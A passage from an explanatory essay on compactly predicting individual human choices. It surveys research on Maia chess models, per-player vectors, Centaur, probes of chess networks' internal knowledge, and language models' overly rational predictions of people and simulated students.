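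The short vector worked much better because of the preparation with prototypes. When Tang and colleagues fitted a vector in the original Maia-2, 20 games improved accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.8 after the preparation. Letting all the weights change for each new player helped little. It gave 54.0 percent accuracy with 500 games, and with 20 games it did slightly worse than the vector alone. A few hundred bits can therefore hold nearly everything this network could learn about a player from that many games, provided that the shared part describes how players vary. The vector still had to be fitted to each player, because averaging the vectors of similar prototypes predicted only about as well as Maia-2 did from the rating alone.

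The same method gave small improvements in predicting writers' text. It used 100 well-represented authors as prototypes. When a language model started from prototypes similar to an obscure author, it predicted that author's text better for 22 out of 30 obscure authors and slightly worse for the other eight.

Maia-2 does not search, so these results show that a predictor can work without search and with very little data about each person. Better shared knowledge has also helped more than personal vectors, since Maia-3 reached 57.1 percent accuracy without such vectors, though on another set of positions. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that accuracy does not capture the natural variability of people's choices. The savings in bits partly address this objection, because they depend on the probability a model gives to each move.

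### Small networks for single subjects

Psychology experiments record far fewer choices per person than Lichess does. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted a small recurrent network to each subject in six tasks where the best option changes over time. The network carries a few numbers from one choice to the next and updates them after each reward, much as a learner updates cached values. The researchers wanted to know how many of these numbers the network needs to predict a subject as well as possible.

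Networks that tracked one to four quantities were enough to predict the choices of monkeys, rats and mice. People's choices, in more complicated tasks, required 5 to 20. Even so, networks that tracked only two to four predicted people's choices better than any of the established cognitive models that tracked the same number.

Like cached values, these running numbers need no storage, so the per-person data are just the fixed parameters that control the updates. A network that tracks one or two numbers has 40 to 80 parameters, while the cognitive models have 2 to 10. In this type of network, tracking five numbers takes at least 150 parameters and tracking 20 takes at least 1,500.

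A short experiment provides too little data to justify 150 parameters per person. In one task, each person chose among three options 160 times. A plain list of those choices takes 254 bits, while storing 150 parameters would take about 550 bits. Networks fitted separately to each subject also needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject before they predicted better than the cognitive models.

Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained one "teacher" network on all subjects, with a vector for each, and trained the small networks to reproduce its predictions. For one mouse, this reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350. The results for people relied on the same method. For Alice, the shared teacher and the vectors would be the compact format. The small networks are more useful for understanding what a subject does. The researchers worked out a rule with four settings from a small network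 that tracked two numbers. In this rule, an unrewarded option's value drifts toward the value of the other option. Many of a small network's parameters may therefore be redundant.

### Predicting participants nobody has fitted

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama fine-tuned on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The fine-tuning added 0.15 percent more parameters, which are the same for every participant. Centaur stores nothing about the individual people it predicts. It predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, which it receives as text.

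The researchers left a tenth of the participants out of Centaur's training data. For these people, Centaur needed an average of 0.63 bits per response, compared with 0.84 for the original Llama and 0.81 for established cognitive models. (The figure of 0.94 bits in the comparison with CORE came from another collection of experiments.) Centaur also still predicted responses better than the original Llama when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task, added a third option, or gave it logic problems, which were not in its fine-tuning data.

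It is unclear how much of Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models comes from knowing the individual. In each cognitive model, Binz and colleagues used the same settings for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each person. In a smaller study of choices between two products, Binz and colleagues fitted the settings to each participant. With Centaur's help, they found a short formula that combines counting the good reviews with trusting the most reliable reviewer. The formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

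Namazova and colleagues also tested whether Centaur behaves like a person when it continues from its own choices. In one task, the first of two options pays off 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, until the odds switch after 50 rounds. A rule that repeats the previous choice predicts most of an adaptable person's choices, but when it continues from its own choices, it tends to stay with the same option and miss the switch. Centaur predicted simulated participants better than Llama did, yet in some runs where it continued from its own choices, it never changed options after the switch. In another task, Centaur did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left. This conflicts with Binz and colleagues' own simulations of that task, which found humanlike exploration.

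Other critics question whether Centaur uses its instructions. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) examined four tasks on which it had done especially well. Without the instructions, Centaur still predicted better than the cognitive models on all four. With only the participant's earlier choices, it still beat them on two. It predicted best with the full text, so it was using some of the other information. Liu and Ding suggest that it also picks up simple patterns, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate responses.

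Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur is moving toward a model of behavior without cognition. Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. These objections are serious for a theory of the mind but matter less to Alice, who needs only the probability of the next choice. She can use a tendency to repeat responses whether or not it is evidence about planning.

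### Learning about a person along the way

Centaur's design shows that the weights need not contain a record of the individual. A predictor can infer what a person is like from their earlier behavior, but its early predictions are worse, which makes Alice's residual larger.

Suppose a driver takes the river road on 90 of 100 mornings, in no particular order. A predictor told the 90 percent rate in advance needs 46.9 bits to record her choices. Another predictor starts with no information and, after she has taken the river road on k of n mornings, gives it a probability of

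(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The predictor's estimate of her rate is one half on the first morning and approaches 90 percent as evidence accumulates. The total is 50.6 bits, 3.7 more than if the predictor knew the rate from the start. If she takes the river road on nine of the first ten mornings, more than half of the extra bits fall in those ten. Storing her rate would take about 3.3 bits plus a small constant, so the total is almost the same whether Alice stores the rate or lets the predictor learn it.

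Knowledge of other people can limit the extra bits needed while learning to predict a new driver. Suppose the shared model describes 16 types of driver. The predictor starts by giving each type equal weight, then raises the weight of the types that predicted her turns well. If she belongs to one of the types, encoding her log takes at most log2 16 = 4 bits more than if the predictor had been told her type, however long the log is. For 1,100 types, the limit is about 10 bits. If she fits no type well, the prediction errors continue for as long as she drives.

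Unrelated habits still take many bits to describe, because one habit can't be used to predict the next. In the city where a driver leaves the plan in 60 of 200 situations, a stored list of exceptions takes 271 bits. A predictor given only how often she leaves the plan also needs 271 bits to record her first trip through all 200 situations. Once it has stored her habits, later trips take almost no bits if those habits never change. Learning from earlier behavior therefore moves the 271 bits from the bias data to the residual without reducing them.

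A predictor that learns this way also needs the person's history every time it makes a prediction. Centaur's input held one experimental session, up to about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A driver's ten-year log would be much longer, and a short extract might leave out a junction where she has an unusual habit. Summarizing the log in a vector avoids rereading it, but somebody has to fit the vector first.

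### Why small gains are hard to interpret

Information about an individual may barely improve predictions because people are alike, because there is too little data, or because the fitting method is poor. The success at recognizing players makes the first explanation unlikely for chess, even though personal data improve move matching by only a few points. Fine-tuning a whole network on 1,000 games per player suggested that personal data were useless, but Tang and colleagues found a gain with 20 games.

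The players in these studies may also be unusual. McIlroy-Young and colleagues chose people with stable ratings. The new players in Tang and colleagues' tests had played thousands of games, most of which the researchers hid to imitate a short history. Beginners who are still improving could be harder to describe, because their vectors would go out of date.

Some tasks limit how much people can differ. When a chess position has only one sensible recapture, almost every player makes it. In an experiment with two options, knowing a person perfectly saves at most one bit per choice. Commuters choose among many routes and build up habits over years, so describing each commuter could take much more data than describing a chess player.

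None of these studies separates data about a person's biases from data about their goals. A chess player's vector could encode a taste for attacking, a memorized opening and a tendency to overlook knight moves. The test with blunders comes closest to isolating bias, because a blunder works against a player who only wants to win. But some players may accept a worse position for a more exciting game, and it is impossible to tell from behavior alone whether a move reflects a mistake or that preference.

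## What networks trained to predict people contain

A network's accuracy does not show how it stores what it has learned about people. Maia-2 predicts moves at 11 rating levels with a single set of weights. It might contain a shared planner that searches less deeply for weaker players. It could instead compute the same facts about the board at every level and use the rating to adjust how those facts affect the predicted move. Or it might store largely separate rules for each level, like the separate tables in Alice's message. Measurements inside the network can rule out some of these possibilities.

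### Chess knowledge at every rating

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied what changes inside Maia-2 when only the rating changes. They collected 1.15 million positions in which the network predicts a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move from some higher setting upward. For example, when a bishop attacks an undefended knight, Maia-2 may predict a move that loses the knight at a low setting and one that saves it at a high setting. Either the network does not represent the threat at the low setting, or it does and predicts that the player will not act on it.

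Jiao and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity, on 172 facts they call concepts. Of these, 128 concern whether the attackers of a piece on a particular square outnumber its defenders, and the others include forks, pins and open files. The probes were right about 96 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and a typical probe's accuracy varied by only 0.6 percentage points across the 11 settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93 percent accurate at the lowest. The network therefore represents these facts in nearly the same format for beginners and experts, which is hard to reconcile with separate rules for each level.

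Jiao and colleagues then tested whether this information is enough to find the better move. Maia-2's output layer turns 1,024 numbers into a score for each possible move. They retrained only this layer, using the best move as the right answer at every setting. They trained a separate layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough examples and tested it on new positions. In another experiment, they left all the weights unchanged and amplified internal features associated with a concept. The table shows how often each version predicted the best move, in percent.

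| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The retrained layer has close to two million weights, so it could learn a lot, but it can only recombine the 1,024 numbers it receives. When the researchers trained it only on the network's activity at the highest setting, it still reached 80.0 percent in the lowest band. The information behind the stronger move must therefore be present at low settings too, in much the same form. The original output layer is identical at every setting, so the rating must also change something in those 1,024 numbers that shifts the layer's output toward a different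 move. Jiao and colleagues conclude that weak performance under one condition can understate what a model could do with the knowledge it has.

The choice of positions favors this result, because the study included only positions where Maia-2 finds the best move at its highest setting. Missing knowledge would be most likely to show in positions where the network never finds it. The network's design also favors the result. Maia-2's first stage processes the board without the rating, so what it computes is the same for players of every rating. The rating enters only in the two attention blocks that follow. The retrained layers were also specialized. At settings of 1200 and above, a layer trained for one concept did worse on average than the original layer on positions that involved other concepts.

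A more important limit for studying planning is that a program can check all 172 concepts from the current board, without considering what happens several moves later. A chess player who looks only one move ahead can still see which pieces are under attack, so a shared planner with an adjustable depth might pass every one of these tests. Jiao and colleagues leave multi-move planning to future work.

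### Skill as a small adjustment

A network that shares its chess knowledge across skill levels can store very little for each level. Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, stores two learned vectors of 128 numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000, and interpolates linearly between them for every other rating. A player rated 1500 gets 70 percent of the weak vector and 30 percent of the strong one. The rest of what the model encodes about how 1500-rated players differ from 2500-rated players is in the shared weights.

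A network can also learn to estimate a player's skill without being given a rating. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model only to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million Lichess games. A probe of the model's internal activity could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3 percent on a network with random weights, so part of the signal is easy to read from the moves themselves, but training the network added about 21 percentage points.

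Karvonen then averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference as a "skill vector". The table shows the percentage of games that the larger of two models won against the weakest level of Stockfish when Karvonen added or subtracted such a vector.

| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
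|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

Karvonen suggests that the random moves look like weak play, so the model predicts more of it. Adding the skill vector recovered a lot of playing strength that the model had but was not using. This resembles the result for Maia-2, except that here the model inferred the skill level from the game, so Alice would not have to send the rating. Centaur likewise needs no stored record of the participants it predicts.

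Neither experiment shows what kind of knowledge the skill setting controls. A skill vector could raise the win rate by making a model search further, attend more to threats, or use better rules of thumb.

### Look-ahead inside chess networks

The best evidence that a chess network can learn to look ahead comes from Leela. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network that proposes Leela's moves, with Leela's search switched off. The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it, and White then checkmates with a rook. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook move before it plays the knight move.

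Leela handles each of the 64 squares separately, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They replaced the activity at a square with activity from a slightly altered position and measured how much less likely the right first move became. Interfering with the square where the third move would land (the rook's square in the example) had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50 to 13 percent. The effect was much smaller for almost all other squares. The researchers also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. A simple probe could read the third move from the network with 92 percent accuracy. Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that Leela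 can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, depending on the position.

Leela's network learned to predict which moves a search of many positions would select, and it did not learn from people. It is a favorable case for the compression argument because it predicts a planner. Human players search much less and make many mistakes that no search would explain, so the same result does not necessarily hold for Maia, which predicts human moves.

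Even in Leela, look-ahead does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a predicted move from each layer and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer had the solution but the final output did not. The look-ahead seemed to work normally, but later layers replaced the solution, usually a sacrifice, with a safer move. When the researchers made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had lost in this way.

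An arrangement like this could help a network predict people. The network could find the best move by looking ahead, then predict a different move for players who would probably miss it. It would contain a shared planner plus bias data, but its predictions for low-rated players would look like those of a network with no planner, so move-matching scores could not show which network had one.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) comes closest to testing this in a network trained on human moves. Litman disabled each of the 128 attention heads in the 23-million-parameter Maia-3, one at a time, and measured how much the score of a given move changed at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the average layer of the heads that mattered moved deeper into the network, by 0.88 layers for knight forks, in which a knight attacks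 the king and queen together, and by a little over 0.5 for forks by other pieces. These are moderate shifts in a network of eight layers. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads became four to eight times as influential for knight forks. At least one of those two focuses on squares a knight's move apart.

Solutions that need more look-ahead did not shift further to later layers, as they should if the rating set the depth of a search. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, which are too close to distinguish. The type of move predicted the shift much better than the length of the solution did. This suggests that a higher rating brings in more specialized pattern detectors, but the evidence is indirect. A shift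 to a later layer does not mean the network searches further ahead, and even quiet moves and blunders shifted to later layers.

Nobody seems to have published a study that runs Jenner and colleagues' tests on Maia. The tests should be feasible on Maia-3, because it also handles each square separately. If Maia-3 contained a planner that gets weaker as the rating falls, interfering with the third move's square should have a larger effect at 2500 than at 1100. If it always looked ahead and overrode the result when predicting weaker players, a probe should read the third move equally well at both ratings. If it relied on patterns alone, the third move's square should have no special importance at either rating.

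### Language models and human rationality

Language models learn from text by and about enormous numbers of people, whose goals vary far more than those of people playing chess. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models from 2024 predict people's choices, using the 9,831 pairs of gambles that Peterson and colleagues had analyzed. The researchers asked the models to predict an individual's choice, to estimate the share of people choosing each gamble, or to choose as if they were participants. The results were similar for all three tasks.

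The table gives correlations for the first task, where 1 means perfect agreement in rank order and 0 means none. "Expected value" stands for always choosing the gamble that pays more on average.

| Model | With expected value, answering directly | With expected value, after reasoning | With people, answering directly | With people, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
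| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's own choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, all five predicted more rational choices than people make, and the two GPT-4 models predicted almost perfect rationality. The reasoning also brought their predictions somewhat closer to people's choices. But in a trial on 1,000 problems, the models that reasoned gave the same answer every time, which amounts to predicting that everybody will agree. Alice would need many extra bits if she used such predictions. If 60 percent of people choose a gamble, a model that gives the right probability needs an average of 0.97 bits per choice. One that gives the popular gamble a 99 percent probability needs 2.7 bits, while treating each choice as a coin flip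 needs only 1.

People make a related mistake. In another task, the models saw 47 choices between sets of candies and judged how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking after reasoning correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, which correlated at 0.98 with that of a model that assumes rational choice. Liu and colleagues think language models can seem convincingly human partly because they behave as we expect other people to behave. Gershman and colleagues' observers, who mostly expected a character to take a new shortcut, may also have assumed rational choice.

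Newer models probably still lean toward rational choices, though the evidence is less direct. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximize expected gains by default, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also finds that models and people differ systematically in risky choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models give more humanlike answers to questions about preferences, but often give rational answers to questions about beliefs. These studies mainly test what the models choose themselves. A model could choose rationally and still predict that people will not, so it is uncertain whether the newest models would repeat the errors that Liu and colleagues found.

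The description of models as "too rational" also holds only on average. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had language models simulate participants in business experiments, including one about forecasting. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the latest surprise and 1 means fully adjusting to it, people scored 0.59 in a stable environment where the ideal was 0, and 0.89 in an unstable one where the ideal was 0.94. The models adjusted less than people in both environments, which put them closer to the ideal in the stable one but further from it in the unstable one.

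The models may contain more information about human error than their predictions use. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people chose. Centaur's small addition to Llama also made Llama much better at predicting people. These results fit the idea that a model has shared knowledge it can use in different ways, but they do not show whether that knowledge includes a planner. It is also hard to attribute the rational bias to prediction training, because developers trained all of these models further to give helpful and correct answers, and Liu and colleagues point out that editors remove many mistakes from the text that models learn from.

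### Simulated students

Education researchers face a more obvious form of the problem because they want a language model to make a beginner's mistakes. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" an expert method when it plays a novice. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated children that teachers practice with. Each child has a profile of what it knows and misunderstands. The researchers reran moments when a child had shown too much knowledge. In a subtraction task, GPT-5.3-chat contradicted the profile in 61.7 percent of runs when it saw only the teacher's question, and in 70 to 90 percent when it also saw the preceding conversation.

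More capable models generally broke the profile less often. More reasoning did not help, and in conversations GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with high reasoning effort than with none. Because Xu and colleagues started from known failures, their percentages do not measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared playing a student with predicting one. They gave the same language model the records of real students and asked which questions each would get right. When the model played the students, it gave nearly all of them the same level of ability. This level could be too low or too high. Third graders who actually got 83 percent of their math questions right scored about 50 percent in simulation, while candidates in a Brazilian science exam who got 39 percent scored about 82 percent.

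In their alternative, the model describes the student in the third person. It first writes what the student can probably do on the question and what error to expect, then answers within those limits. One question asks for the average speed of someone who walks 300 meters at 10 meters a minute and back at 15. The right answer is 12, because the person spends more time walking at the slower speed. The model predicted that one student would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, and that student did get the question wrong. When the model instead played the same student, it answered 12.

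With this method, the simulated averages came within two percentage points of the real ones on all three sets of questions. Individual answers were much harder to predict. For the third graders, the simulation correctly predicted whether an answer would be right 75 percent of the time, but predicting that every answer would be right would have been correct 83 percent of the time. On the other two sets, the method beat the best constant guess by only two or three points. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the explicit description of the student's state, so changing the request from acting to predicting was not enough by itself. That description is a form of per-person data, and the model needed it even though it could already do the mathematics.

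### Predicting an error and making one

Jiang and colleagues reason that a model must know the right solution to judge where a student will depart from it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar but more general argument about GPTs, the language models that OpenAI trains to predict text. He argues that predicting what somebody will write can take more ability than writing it. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the two primes. A reader who sees only the product must factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder.

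Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. Training rewards a model for predicting human errors, which is different from being prone to them. An actress who knows you well could play you and make the same errors you would, without being as error-prone herself. He concludes that predicting human text is harder than being human, and that it would be surprising if a system trained to do it came to think as humans do.

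The extra ability is worth having when it shortens the total description. If each prime has 512 binary digits, a predictor that cannot factor needs about 500 bits to record the first prime, and can get the second by dividing the product by the first. A simple factoring program is only a few lines long, so storing it would save space after a handful of examples. But factoring numbers this large takes vastly more steps than a network can perform for one prediction, which is an extreme case of Vendrov's objection about computation. A network trained on such text would leave the primes in the residual, however strongly the training objective rewarded factoring.

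Some commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected on similar grounds. They agreed that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but said this does not show what a particular network will learn. One added that although predicting the next word almost perfectly is harder than being human, predicting it moderately well may not be. According to a later reviewer, Yudkowsky's replies defend only the narrower claim that human ability is not enough to solve the prediction task.

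The chess results support part of the argument. At its lowest setting, Maia-2 predicts blunders while representing the threats that make them blunders, like the actress. But the same network has to predict players rated above 2000, so it would need this knowledge even if predicting beginners did not require it. A network trained only on weak players would give a cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues' network for players rated up to 1000 outplayed them, but a majority vote among their moves can explain this without any planning beyond the players' own.

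Greater ability doesn't guarantee better predictions either. Stockfish plays far better than any human but predicts human moves worse than Maia does. The language models in Liu and colleagues' study could calculate expected values but relied on them too much in their predictions. To predict an error, a system needs to know which considerations a person will miss, and solving the problem correctly provides only part of that knowledge. Adding a search barely improves predictions of ordinary chess players' moves, so the useful extra knowledge there seems to be about what people overlook.

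Yudkowsky doubts that predictors will think like the people they predict, and his doubt fits Maia-2 rather well. A beginner who leaves a knight undefended has often not noticed the bishop attacking it. When Maia-2 predicts the same move, the threat can still be read from its internal activity, so even an accurate prediction does not copy the beginner's thinking.
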